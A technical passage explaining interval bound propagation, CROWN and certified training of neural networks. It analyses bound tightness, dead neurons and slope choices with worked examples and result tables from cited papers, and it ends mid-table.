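One remedy is to start with smaller weights, which make every interval narrower. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), uses this approach to stabilise IBP training. They calculated that a layer with n inputs per neuron multiplies the expected interval width by (n/2)·E|W|, where E|W| is the average size of a weight and the 1/2 comes from the ReLU. Under the widely used Xavier initialisation, this factor is √n/4, which reaches 45 for the largest layer in their experiments, with 32,768 inputs. Their own initialisation uses a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1, so the expected width stays the same from layer to layer.

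Rescaling the weights solves a problem for the optimiser but does not change tightness. Multiplying a weight matrix by a positive constant multiplies both boxes by the same constant, so the ratio between them stays the same. This is why the variance of the weights does not appear in the formula for τ(d). Rescaling does not help with certification either. In a network without biases, it multiplies the true margin and its IBP bound by the same positive constant, so a negative bound stays negative.

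In a ReLU network with 500 neurons per layer and Shi and colleagues' initialisation, the IBP intervals keep their width from layer to layer, while the range of values the neurons can take shrinks to about 8% of its previous size at each layer. The bounds therefore get looser, but interval width alone doesn't show it. When *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* applied the same initialisation to increasingly deep networks, tightness fell exponentially, yet the loss computed from IBP bounds improved slightly.

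### What CROWN recovers and what it does not

CROWN's backward substitution multiplies the signed weight matrices together and takes absolute values once, at the input. If every neuron stays active or stays inactive over the whole box, the bounding lines coincide with the activation function, and CROWN's output box is the tightest possible. The tightness τ is then the ratio of CROWN's width to IBP's. It is also the ratio of IBP's certified radius to CROWN's, because both methods start from the same margin at the centre of the box and, as ε grows, IBP's lower bound falls 1/τ times as fast as CROWN's.

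CROWN can be as loose as IBP when neurons are unstable. Removing the biases from the example gives a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(0.9x), with y = a₁ − a₂ as before. Both neurons now switch on at x = 0, and the true range of y is [0, 0.1]. IBP gives [−0.9, 1], and CROWN with its default lines gives [−1, 0.9], which is just as wide. Both neurons still depend on the same x, but CROWN bounds each with its own pair of lines, and the errors of the two pairs add up. The triangle LP gives a tighter interval, [−0.45, 0.5], but it is still far from exact.

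CROWN removes the looseness that comes from ignoring linear dependence between neurons, but not the looseness that comes from relaxing unstable ones. Which of the two dominates depends on the radius, because more neurons are unstable over larger boxes. Neurons start to become unstable far below the true robust radius, which probably helps to explain why CROWN's average certified radius was only 5 to 14 times IBP's in Jovanović and colleagues' experiments, even though the tightness of PGD-trained networks can be below 0.01.

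Two experiments suggest that most of IBP's error comes from ignoring the dependence between neurons. Wang and colleagues' verifier, ReluVal, represents each neuron as a linear expression in the inputs, but uses plain intervals wherever a neuron might be negative. Even this partial tracking of dependence cut the overestimation of output ranges by 86% compared with plain interval arithmetic, on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and digit recognition.

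Krukowski and colleagues used affine arithmetic, which is exact on linear layers and adds an error term for each unstable ReLU. They compared its output box with IBP's and with the smallest box around the outputs of 1,000 random points from the input region. On medium and large MNIST networks, affine arithmetic came close to the sampled box, while IBP often returned uninformative intervals of width 1 for class probabilities. The gap between the two methods was widest on networks trained in the standard way. Random points rarely produce the most extreme outputs, so the sampled box is probably too small and affine arithmetic is probably closer to the true output range than the comparison suggests. The inputs, though, were artificial blends of two images, chosen to lie near a decision boundary.

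### Why ordinary training leaves the bounds loose

Random weights are only the starting point, and training could in principle tighten the bounds. Standard training has no term that would make it do so. The function y = a₁ − a₂ from the first example equals 0.1x for every x above −2. So does

y = 0.1·ReLU(x + 2) − 0.2,

which needs one hidden neuron instead of two. IBP is exact on this version and 19 times too wide on the other. Any loss computed from the outputs at training points in that range is identical for the two networks. Gowal and colleagues note that their IBP loss turns into the ordinary classification loss when ε is zero. The part that disappears is the part that depends on interval widths.

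Adversarial training also cannot distinguish between the two versions above, because an attack such as PGD uses the network's outputs and input gradients at individual points, and these are the same for both versions. Adversarial training makes networks resist attacks by reducing how far their outputs can actually move. This shrinks the best box but does not necessarily shrink the IBP box any faster, which fits the earlier finding that PGD training barely changes tightness.

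Most people also penalise large weights, and paths that cancel waste weight, so in the example such a penalty would favour the version with one neuron. Tsay (2026) says in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* that the usual penalties on the absolute or squared size of weights do narrow interval bounds, but only indirectly, because they treat all weights alike wherever they are in the network. Interval widths multiply from layer to layer, so the same weight can matter far more in one place than in another.

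Tsay tested a more direct remedy on small networks that approximate known mathematical functions, adding the average IBP width of the hidden neurons to the training loss. The intervals covered the whole input domain, a much larger region than the boxes used for robustness. With the weakest penalty, the average test error on three functions of two variables was 0.40 to 0.78 times that of networks trained without a penalty, depending on depth. With a penalty ten times as strong, the number of unstable neurons in networks with three hidden layers fell from all 75 to between 32 and 43 on two of the functions, while the average error at that depth was almost unchanged. Networks that fit about as well and had much tighter bounds therefore existed, but training with the ordinary loss had not found them.

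Interval bounds may be harder to keep tight on image classifiers. Practitioners make these networks wide and deep to improve accuracy, but width and depth both loosen the bounds at the start of training. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* compared five training methods on CIFAR-10 and found that the methods that produced tighter networks also produced lower accuracy on clean images. On such data, minimising the standard loss may itself loosen the bounds.

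## How interval training makes interval bounds tight

IBP training puts the width of the interval box into the loss. Paths whose effects cancel widen that box but add little to the output, so gradient descent weakens them. Training also pushes many neurons into the range where they output zero, which stops perturbations from passing through them. Both changes tighten the interval bounds, but both can reduce accuracy.

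### The pull on cancelling paths

In a linear network, the centre of the IBP box is the network's actual output. The IBP lower bound on a margin is therefore the clean margin minus a radius:

m_IBP,i = mᵢ(x) − rᵢ

If the loss ℓ takes these bounds in place of the margins, its derivative with respect to rᵢ is

pᵢ = exp(−m_IBP,i) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−m_IBP,j)).

All the pᵢ are close to 0 when IBP certifies the input by a large margin, and they add up to nearly 1 when some bound is far below zero. So the pressure to narrow the intervals is strongest on inputs that IBP is far from certifying. It also grows with the perturbation radius ε, because rᵢ is proportional to ε.

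Ordinary gradient descent can adjust the weights in response to this pressure. Tsay points out that the IBP recursion consists of affine maps and max(·, 0), like the forward pass of a ReLU network. Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe IBP training as standard training of a second, larger ReLU network with the same depth. This second network takes the two corners x − ε and x + ε as inputs and outputs the margin bounds. It classifies an image correctly exactly when IBP certifies the original network on that image. They conjecture that this simple structure helps the optimiser.

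The earlier example with two hidden neurons shows what the pressure does. It had

a₁ = ReLU(x + 2), a₂ = ReLU(0.9x + 2) and y = a₁ − a₂,

with x between −1 and 1. Suppose training lowers both input weights, 1 and 0.9, by the same amount δ. The output is still 0.1x everywhere in the box, so neither the clean loss nor the loss under a PGD attack changes. But the IBP radius falls from 1.9 to 1.9 − 2δ. At δ = 0.9 it reaches 0.1, the second neuron has become a constant, and IBP is exact.

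In real networks, such an improvement rarely comes without a tradeoff. The same weights are used for many inputs and classes, so a change that narrows one interval may shrink the margin for another input or class.

### The early phase of training

The optimiser can make little use of this pressure early in training, when interval bounds are still very loose. In CROWN-IBP training, Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the IBP margin bound with a mixture,

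(1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP.

The mixture is a valid lower bound because both of its parts are. In most of the experiments, β fell linearly from 1 to 0 while ε rose to its target. Over the same period, the average difference between the two bounds shrank to nearly zero on both networks tracked, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with no clean-loss term, this schedule lowered the verified error from 71.22% to 66.94% and the clean error from 59.41% to 54.02%. Both training runs ended by minimising the same IBP loss, so the gain came from the path the optimiser took.

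Shi and colleagues used pure IBP throughout training but narrowed its bounds at the start. They used smaller initial weights and penalised any layer whose average interval was more than twice as wide as the input's, phasing out the penalty as ε rose. These changes, together with batch normalisation and a penalty on unbalanced neuron states, gave an average verified error of 65.58% after 160 passes over the data, compared with 3,200 passes for the CROWN-IBP result.

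### What exact interval bounds require

Interval bounds are exact only if all nonzero paths between an input and an output have the same sign. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* shows how restrictive this condition is in a two-layer linear network.

Take two inputs, j and j′, and two outputs, i and i′, and suppose that no weight is zero. Write U for the first weight matrix and V for the second. A hidden neuron k lies on one path for each of the four input-output pairs, and the product of those four path strengths is

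(V_ik U_kj)(V_ik U_kj′)(V_i′k U_kj)(V_i′k U_kj′) = (V_ik V_i′k U_kj U_kj′)²,

which is positive. If IBP is exact, each path has the same sign as the total effect of its input on its output. The product of the four total effects must then be positive as well, so any three of their signs determine the fourth.

For a network with d inputs and d outputs, the signs in one row and one column of the product matrix VU determine all the others. So 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, or 19 of 100 when d is 10.

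For a classifier, this means that any two class scores must either move in the same direction whichever input changes or move in opposite directions whichever input changes. With ten classes, at least five scores would have to rise and fall together whichever pixel changed, differing only in how strongly they responded. More layers make the condition stricter because more paths have to agree.

Zero weights relax the requirement that paths agree in sign. If the first weight matrix is the identity, each input reaches each output along a single path, so IBP is exact whatever the signs in the second matrix. A ReLU that is off has a similar effect because it removes every path through it. A network can therefore have tight interval bounds because its paths agree in sign or because few paths remain.

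### The theorem on IBP training

The sign condition describes exact networks but does not show that training moves towards them. The same paper has a theorem about this for deep linear networks. Let

W* = |W_L ⋯ W₁| and W† = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|

be the matrices that give the radii of the best box and the IBP box, and let R(ε) be the average cross-entropy loss computed on the IBP box. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

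- Every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1.
- Propagation tightness is the same for every input-output pair, so W* = τW† with τ > 0. All entries of W† are positive, and both matrices and τ vary smoothly with the weights.
- In relative terms, W* is much less sensitive to the weights than W† is. For every entry, ‖∇W*ᵢⱼ‖/W*ᵢⱼ ≤ c · ‖∇W†ᵢⱼ‖/W†ᵢⱼ, where 0 ≤ c < 1 and 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c. Here M is the largest row sum of W*.

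The conclusion is that, for every ε ≥ 0,

⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0.

IBP adds the difference R(ε) − R(0) to the ordinary loss R(0). Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, the theorem implies that a small step on this difference cannot lower the tightness to first order, though it may leave it unchanged. The theorem does not rule out that a step on R(0) lowers the tightness.

The proof has been formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, so the open question is how often its assumptions hold. The third assumption is demanding. M is the most that any score can change when every input moves by at most 1. For M = 10, c can be at most about 0.046, so W† must be at least about 22 times as sensitive as W*.

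In a two-layer network whose parameters are its weights, the third assumption cannot hold. The partial derivatives for each entry of W* and the matching entry of W† have the same size and differ only in sign. Since W* is never larger than W†, its relative gradient is at least as large, so c would have to be 1 or more. The theorem can therefore apply only to deeper networks, and the evidence that IBP training tightens real ReLU networks comes from measurements.

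### Tightness after training and its cost in accuracy

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* reports these measurements for one four-layer convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
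| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

The IBP box around a typical input is roughly 1,000 and 140 times too wide on the PGD-trained networks, but about 25% and 2% too wide on the IBP-trained ones. The first figure is rough because it comes from a tightness value of 0.001, which has only one significant digit. All four figures are based on local tightness, so they describe very small boxes.

Standard accuracy is 18.2 percentage points lower with IBP training at 2/255 and 27.1 points lower at 8/255. The certified accuracies come from a complete verifier with a 200-second time limit, so loose interval bounds do not explain why they are low.

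The table alone does not prove that tightness causes the loss of accuracy, because IBP training differs from PGD training in other ways too. The same paper's experiments with network width give more direct evidence. They used IBP to train fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at radius 0.1. Widening the layers from 100 to 400 neurons made the bounds slightly looser, lowering the tightness from 0.871 to 0.803, while standard accuracy rose from 85.70% to 90.31% and certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%.

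Width helps partly because narrow layers force interval bounds to grow. Suppose a linear layer compresses d inputs to k numbers and the next layer reconstructs the inputs. If the data varies in only k directions, the reconstruction can be perfect for every data point. But if those directions are random and d is much larger than k, the IBP box grows by a factor of about 0.64k and the best box by about 0.8√k. With k = 100, those factors are 64 and 8. If the hidden layer is as wide as the input, the network can copy each coordinate separately, in which case neither box grows.

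Extra depth did not bring the same benefit. Among CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers, trained with IBP at 2/255, IBP certified the largest share of training images at seven layers. Tightness fell up to that depth and then rose. The paper interprets the rise as stronger regularisation, a stricter limit on what the network can learn. Deeper networks are also harder to optimise with IBP, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy.

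Tightness also depends strongly on the training radius. The same paper reports results for a three-layer network trained at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP training, tightness rose with the radius until it reached 0.98, as expected if the pressure on the weights grows with ε. At radii up to 0.005, or about 1.3/255, the constraint that came with high tightness reduced both standard and certified accuracy. From 0.01 upwards, the gain in certifiability outweighed the loss.

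The constraint can be stronger than necessary even at large radii. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods under matched schedules and tuned settings, found that carefully reducing regularisation is crucial, especially at these radii.

### Dead neurons

Lyu and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2021, based on neuron states. They trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with IBP at 2.2/255 and computed each neuron's input range at 2/255 for 100 test images. Most neurons were dead, whereas more than 95% were unstable in a network with standard training.

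CROWN and IBP both treat a dead neuron as exactly zero, so a tighter verifier has little to improve on a mostly dead network.

IBP training produces so many dead neurons because of how a ReLU changes interval widths. An input interval [l, u] becomes an output interval of width u − l if the neuron is alive, u if it is unstable and 0 if it is dead. Slightly lowering an unstable neuron's bias therefore narrows its output interval by the same amount. Once the neuron is dead for a given input, that input no longer produces a gradient that could revive it. Other inputs can still revive it if the neuron is alive around them.

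Shi and colleagues add that IBP represents a dead neuron exactly but loses the link between input and output at an alive one. An alive neuron can therefore loosen the bounds in later layers, even though its own interval is exact.

They found that a shorter warm-up, in which ε rises more quickly, leaves more neurons dead. They also measured how batch normalisation changes the balance. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron's inputs using their mean and variance over a batch of clean images, then applies a learned scale and shift. The results below are for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255. The unstable share is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

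| Normalisation | Dead | Alive | Unstable | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.57% | 7.37% | 2.06% | 57.36% | 69.91% |
| Shifting only | 84.73% | 13.48% | 1.79% | 55.36% | 68.07% |
| Rescaling only | 80.40% | 16.94% | 2.66% | 54.41% | 67.78% |
| Both | 75.90% | 21.30% | 2.80% | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Shifting centres the intervals nearer zero, which directly keeps some neurons from dying. The benefit of rescaling is less obvious. Shi and colleagues conjecture that it makes optimisation easier, so the network relies less on switching neurons off.

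The fall in both errors suggests that IBP training produces more dead neurons than robustness requires. But batch normalisation also improves standard training, so the better balance of neurons may explain only part of the gain.

CROWN-IBP training should favour dead neurons less strongly than IBP training does, because CROWN's lines are exact for alive neurons as well as dead ones. As expected, Shi and colleagues found about 19% of neurons alive after CROWN-IBP training without any balancing penalty, more than after their improved IBP training in the same setting. *CTBENCH* reports that sparse activations are a general feature of certifiably trained networks.

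### Separating the two explanations

Counts of alive and unstable neurons are hard to compare because they depend on the bounds used to classify the neurons. In the two-neuron example, if a neuron in the next layer receives a₁ − a₂ + 0.5, its true range is [0.4, 0.6], so it is alive. But its IBP range is [−1.4, 2.4], which includes zero, so it would be counted as unstable under IBP.

Loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable but can never make an unstable one look dead, so the dead neurons in an IBP-trained network really are dead. The figure of over 95% for the standard network is only an upper limit on the share of neurons whose sign can change, and it could be far too high if it came from IBP bounds. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* puts the unstable share at about 1% for the networks and radii typical of the literature. Part of the contrast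 in neuron states may therefore be a result of tight bounds as well as a cause of them.

Dead neurons alone probably cannot explain the rise in tightness. With random weights, tightness in a wide layer is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons that are on. Reducing the share of neurons that are on from half to a tenth would therefore multiply tightness by √5, or about 2.2, per hidden layer, and by about 11 over three. The measured increase at 8/255 was about 140-fold. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different architectures, but a tightness of 0.977 also shows directly that the remaining paths hardly cancel, so training must have changed the surviving weights too.

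A more direct test uses LeakyReLU, an activation function that outputs 0.01z instead of zero for negative z. No neuron is then completely dead, because even one with an entirely negative input range passes on 1% of any perturbation. Lyu and colleagues trained such networks with IBP on CIFAR-10, along with versions whose negative slope shrank from 0.01 to zero during training. They verified the networks with IBP and with CROWN-LBP, which carries linear bounds forward through the hidden layers and makes one backward pass from the output. They chose CROWN-LBP's bounding lines to guarantee bounds at least as tight as IBP's.

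| Negative slope | Radius | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, CROWN-LBP | Error under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2/255 | 52.02% | 47.26% | 44.22% |
| 0.01, falling to 0 | 2/255 | 53.77% | 51.62% | 46.71% |
| 0.01 | 8/255 | 69.05% | 68.45% | 66.05% |
| 0.01, falling to 0 | 8/255 | 68.32% | 68.22% | 65.29% |

At 2/255, the tighter verifier lowers the LeakyReLU network's verified error by 4.8 points, more than half of the gap between IBP and the attack. When the slope is zero and neurons can die completely, the gain is only 2.2 points. This supports the view that a tighter verifier helps less when neurons are dead.

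At 8/255, the tighter verifier gains only 0.6 points over IBP on the LeakyReLU network, even though no neuron is completely dead. This suggests that the weights themselves have become better suited to interval bounds. The test is inconclusive, because a neuron that passes on 1% of a perturbation is still close to dead, and nobody has reported the propagation tightness of these networks.

The two verified errors that Lyu and colleagues list for plain ReLU networks, the natural baseline at 2/255, are not comparable because they come from separate training runs. At that radius, however, Gowal and colleagues' exact solver improved on IBP by 5.9 points on a plain ReLU network trained with IBP. Most neurons in such networks are dead, so dead neurons do not guarantee tight interval bounds either.

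## Why CROWN can be looser than intervals on an interval-trained network

Interval bounds are already tight on an IBP-trained network, so a verifier that uses more computation gains little. CROWN can even certify fewer inputs than IBP on such a network, for a separate reason, which is mainly the slope it uses for the lower bounding line. A different slope can remove this disadvantage.

### How much CROWN loses

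In 2019, Zhang and colleagues measured the loss on four-layer convolutional networks trained with IBP. They verified the networks with IBP, with CROWN and with Wong and Kolter's convex adversarial polytope method.

| Data set, radius | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, CROWN | Verified error, polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
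| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 23.49% | 36.85% | 44.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

IBP has the lowest error in every row and the polytope has the highest. The gap between IBP and CROWN grows with the radius. On MNIST it is 1.2 percentage points at radius 0.1, but at 0.4 IBP certifies 83% of the test images and CROWN certifies less than 0.5%. On CIFAR-10 the gap is 2.1 points at 2/255 and 9.3 points at 8/255.

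### The error at a single neuron

Take one neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 2, and suppose that the margin is

y = ReLU(z) + 0.5.

The true minimum is 0.5, and IBP finds it because the interval for ReLU(z) is [0, 2]. Since 2 is larger than |−1|, CROWN's default rule picks the lower line with slope 1, which is z. The bound becomes y ≥ z + 0.5, with a minimum of −0.5, so CROWN fails to certify an input that IBP certifies. A lower line with slope 0 would give the exact bound, y ≥ 0.5.

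The default rule minimises the area between the ReLU and the line αz, which over a range [l, u] that contains zero is

αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2.

But a small area does not guarantee a high minimum. In the example, the line with slope 1 has the smaller area, yet it falls to −1 at the left end of the range, where the ReLU outputs 0. In general it falls to l, so CROWN's lower bound at such a neuron can be up to |l| looser than IBP's. The upper line is no looser than IBP's upper bound, because it never rises above u.

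The polytope's lower line is parallel to its upper line, with slope u/(u − l). Its lower bound on y is −0.17 whether z ranges over [−1, 2] or [−2, 1]. CROWN's bound is −0.5 on the first range but exact on the second, where the default slope is 0. The polytope's lower bound is therefore loose at every unstable neuron, while CROWN's is exact at those whose range is mostly negative. IBP training pushes neurons towards negative inputs, which probably explains why the polytope does worst in the table.

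### How the errors build up over layers

Now let the neuron feed a second one, again with z₁ between −1 and 2:

z₂ = 1 − ReLU(z₁) and m = 1.5 − ReLU(z₂).

This network has a single path from input to output, so nothing can cancel and IBP is exact. It gives z₂ the range [−1, 1] and the margin a lower bound of 0.5.

CROWN bounds z₂ from above by putting the lower line in place of ReLU(z₁), which gives z₂ ≤ 1 − z₁ ≤ 2. The computed range of z₂ is now [−1, 2] instead of [−1, 1], and this raises the second neuron's upper line from (z₂ + 1)/2 to 2(z₂ + 1)/3. Substituting back to the input gives

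m ≥ 1.5 − 2(2 − z₁)/3,

whose minimum is −0.5. CROWN-IBP uses the same default slopes but takes the range of z₂ from IBP, and it gets a lower bound of 0. Of CROWN's total error of 1, half therefore comes from the final substitution, and the other half comes from a hidden range that an earlier error had already widened.

Real layers are wide, so errors from many neurons can add up in one neuron of the next layer. Suppose 100 unstable neurons with range [−1, 2] feed the next neuron with a weight of 0.1 each. IBP's lower bound on their total contribution is 0, while CROWN's can be as low as −10. Wider ranges can also make CROWN treat a neuron as unstable when IBP shows it is dead, and the bounding lines CROWN then needs for that neuron add more error. LeCates and Wu note that the looseness from poor slopes compounds through later layers.

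Measurements in *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) fit this account, although the networks were not chosen for IBP training. Lyu, Ko and colleagues replaced CROWN's default lines with lines found by gradient descent. On MNIST networks with 20 ReLUs per layer, this increased the average certified radius by 6.5% with five layers and 30.8% with 20 layers.

### Why the default slope suits some networks and not others

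A slope of 1 can also help, as in the small network from the start, which has

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1.5, z₂ = x₁ and m = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 0.6,

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Lowering the second neuron's bias by 1 makes that neuron dead. The table gives the lower bound on the margin in both versions for three slopes of the first neuron's lower line.

| Method | Second neuron unstable | Second neuron dead |
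|---|---|---|
| CROWN, slope 0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| CROWN, slope 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| CROWN, slope 1 (default) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| IBP | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| True minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With slope α, the lower bound on the margin is 0.1 + 0.5α − |α − 0.5| in the first version and 0.6 − 0.5α in the second. A positive slope adds a multiple of x₁ to CROWN's final inequality. In the first version, this multiple offsets the −x₁/2 from the second neuron and improves the bound. The second version has no such term, so any positive slope lowers the bound.

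The default rule gives slope 1 in both versions because the first neuron's range is [−0.5, 3.5] in each. The rule uses only that range, but the best slope also depends on the other terms in the margin. IBP training weakens cancelling paths and makes many neurons dead. Both changes reduce the benefit of a positive slope, but its drawback remains wherever an unstable neuron has u ≥ |l|.

### IBP as a special case of CROWN

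Lyu and colleagues showed in 2021 that IBP is CROWN with constant bounding lines. Suppose CROWN bounds every neuron, stable or not, by

ReLU(l) ≤ a ≤ ReLU(u).

Backward substitution then stops after one layer, because the constants contain no z to substitute. For a lower bound, each positive weight multiplies the lower constant and each negative weight multiplies the upper one, which is the interval rule for an affine layer.

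This view underlies their theorem that CROWN is never looser than IBP if its bounding lines are at least as tight as these constants. *Fastened CROWN* helps explain why by proving that CROWN's bound is the optimum of a linear program in which each neuron has one line below it and one above. Tighter lines leave fewer points that satisfy the constraints, so the minimum cannot be lower.

The argument assumes that CROWN uses the same lines for a given neuron in every backward pass, a condition that *Fastened CROWN* calls self-consistency. When this condition didn't hold, tighter lines sometimes gave looser bounds. Standard CROWN meets the condition, so its lower lines with slope 1 are the only reason the theorem doesn't cover it.

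For an unstable ReLU, the constant 0 is the only lower line at least as tight as IBP's constant lower bound, because such a line must stay at or above 0 over the whole range without rising above the ReLU. The usual upper line is already at least as tight as IBP's constant upper bound. CROWN with slope 0 at every unstable neuron therefore cannot be looser than IBP. Jovanović and colleagues give a related guarantee for hBox, which uses IBP's constants only at unstable neurons.

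With these safe lines, CROWN would certify every image that IBP certifies, so its verified error on MNIST at radius 0.4 would be at most IBP's 16.76%, instead of the 99.57% that Zhang and colleagues measured. It might not be much lower than 16.76%, because most neurons in an IBP-trained network are dead, which leaves little to improve.

The safe lines can give looser bounds on a network with standard training. Such a network has many cancelling paths, and with slope 0 CROWN discards the input dependence that would let their effects offset each other. This happens in the small network when its second neuron is unstable.

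### Optimising the slopes

Since no fixed rule suits both kinds of network, α-CROWN chooses the slopes separately for each verification problem. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as variables between 0 and 1 and adjusts them by gradient descent to raise the lower bound. Every slope in that interval gives a valid bound, so the bound still holds if the optimiser stops early.

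In the small network, the best slope is 0.5 when the second neuron is unstable, which gives a bound of 0.35, and 0 when it is dead, which gives 0.6. The bound of 0.35 equals the triangle LP's. Xu and colleagues explain that the slopes correspond to dual variables of the LP, so in any network the best slopes give the LP's bound if both methods use the same intermediate bounds.

Slope 0 is always allowed, so the best slopes cannot give a looser bound than IBP if the intermediate bounds are at least as tight as IBP's. But gradient descent may not find the best slopes. On one CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 ReLUs, the optimised lines in *Fastened CROWN* certified an L2 radius 0.6% smaller than CROWN's.

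Optimising the slopes also takes time. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* describes DeepPoly as α-CROWN with no optimisation steps and slopes of 0 or 1, and says that running T steps requires T full backward passes. Xu and colleagues say that optimising the slopes on a graphics processor can still be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP.

LeCates and Wu's tool Luna optimises slopes starting from CROWN's defaults, and its benchmark runs used 20 optimisation steps. It keeps separate slopes for the lower and upper output bounds, because a slope that tightens one may loosen the other. It also keeps separate slopes for the backward passes that bound hidden neurons. Separate slopes give Luna more freedom to tighten each bound, but they sacrifice self-consistency.

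### Taking the better of two bounds

A simpler remedy is to run IBP as well as CROWN and keep the higher lower bound on each margin. Both bounds are valid, so the higher one is too. It is never looser than IBP's bound, and running IBP adds little computation.

A verifier can do the same for hidden neurons by intersecting their two ranges. This helps in the two-neuron chain but is not enough. IBP's range for z₂ is [−1, 1] and CROWN's is [−1, 2], so their intersection is [−1, 1]. With this range and the default slopes, the final substitution gives a margin bound of 0, which is still below IBP's 0.5, so the verifier must also compare the two methods at the output.

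Luna applies part of this idea by keeping IBP's ranges for neurons that IBP shows to be stable. A neuron that is dead under IBP therefore stays dead in the CROWN analysis. Keeping the IBP range doesn't loosen a stable neuron's relaxation, because its bounding lines are exact however wide the range is.

During slope optimisation, Luna also compares each new intermediate bound with the best so far and keeps the tighter one. Otherwise, a change that improves the output bound could loosen a hidden range and make more neurons unstable. The comparisons start from an ordinary CROWN pass, so they do not by themselves guarantee that an unstable neuron's range is as tight as IBP's. Luna's test suite checks that CROWN is at least as tight as IBP on every test instance, but the one-neuron example shows that default CROWN can be looser.

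Other current tools also keep the original rule as their default. auto_LiRPA, the Python library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN, lists the rule as "adaptive" in its *Bound Options* and offers "zero-lb", which always uses slope 0, as an alternative. MathWorks gives the same default for its own α-CROWN tool. (According to both descriptions, the lower slope is 1 when the upper line's slope exceeds one, but that cannot happen for an unstable ReLU. The original rule corresponds to a threshold of one half.) Anyone who runs plain CROWN with these settings on an IBP-trained network can therefore still run into the problem that Zhang and colleagues measured in 2019.

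Complete verifiers can also recover from a loose bound by using branch and bound. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes α,β-CROWN as running α-CROWN first and branching if the result is too loose. Fixing an unstable ReLU as on or off makes it linear, so there is no slope left to choose at that neuron. A loose first bound then means more computation, but the verifier may still prove the property if it has enough time.

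### Why the intermediate bounds matter for the LP

The triangle LP has no slope to choose, and its triangle lies inside IBP's rectangle over the same range. So it cannot be looser than IBP if its intermediate bounds are at least as tight as IBP's.

The condition on the intermediate bounds is necessary. A triangle over a wider range can extend outside a rectangle over a narrower one. In the two-neuron chain, an LP that takes its range for z₂ from default CROWN has the constraint

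ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2(z₂ + 1)/3.

The LP still includes ReLU(z₁) ≥ 0, so z₂ is at most 1. But at z₂ = 1 the constraint allows the second neuron's output to be 4/3, when its true maximum is 1. The LP's lower bound on the margin is therefore 1.5 − 4/3, or about 0.17, while IBP's is 0.5. With IBP's range for z₂, the same LP also gives 0.5.

The same limit applies to optimised slopes if the intermediate bounds stay fixed. With default CROWN's range for z₂, the best final slope in the chain gives a bound of 0.17, the same as the LP. If α-CROWN also optimises the slope in the backward pass for z₂, the range shrinks to [−1, 1] and the bound rises to 0.5. α-CROWN can therefore give a tighter bound than an LP that uses default CROWN's intermediate bounds.

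Xu and colleagues observed this on a larger network. At first, the LP gave a much tighter bound than CROWN with default slopes. After they optimised the slopes, including those used to compute the intermediate bounds, α-CROWN gave a tighter bound than the LP. A new LP built from the improved intermediate bounds was slightly tighter than α-CROWN. They note that most complete verifiers of the time built their LPs from unoptimised linear bounds or even from interval arithmetic.

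The user often chooses the method that computes the intermediate bounds. In jax_verify, a Python verification library, the user chooses the method that supplies these bounds to the LP, such as IBP (*API Reference*). auto_LiRPA offers a similar choice for linear bounds through its CROWN-IBP and CROWN options.

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) compared LPs built with intermediate bounds from Wong and Kolter's method, from CROWN, and from CROWN with optimised slopes. CROWN's bounds gave much better LP results than Wong and Kolter's. On an IBP-trained network, default CROWN can be looser than IBP, so the best option that takes little computation is to compute intermediate bounds with both methods and intersect them before building the LP.

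## Networks trained with other relaxations or with mixed losses

Training with IBP makes a network easy to verify with IBP. Networks trained with other relaxations are also usually easiest to verify with the relaxation used in their training loss. Many recent methods mix an adversarial loss with interval bounds, and IBP can be anywhere from nearly useless to nearly exact on the resulting networks.

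### Training with one relaxation and verifying with another

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five relaxations, including DeepZ and the IBP variant hBox, then verified each trained network with all five. The table gives the percentage of test images that each verifier certified at radius 0.3. The network in the last row was trained with Zhang and colleagues' schedule.

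| Training | IBP | hBox | DeepZ | CROWN | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8 | 86.8 | 12.4 | 46.7 | 64.9 |
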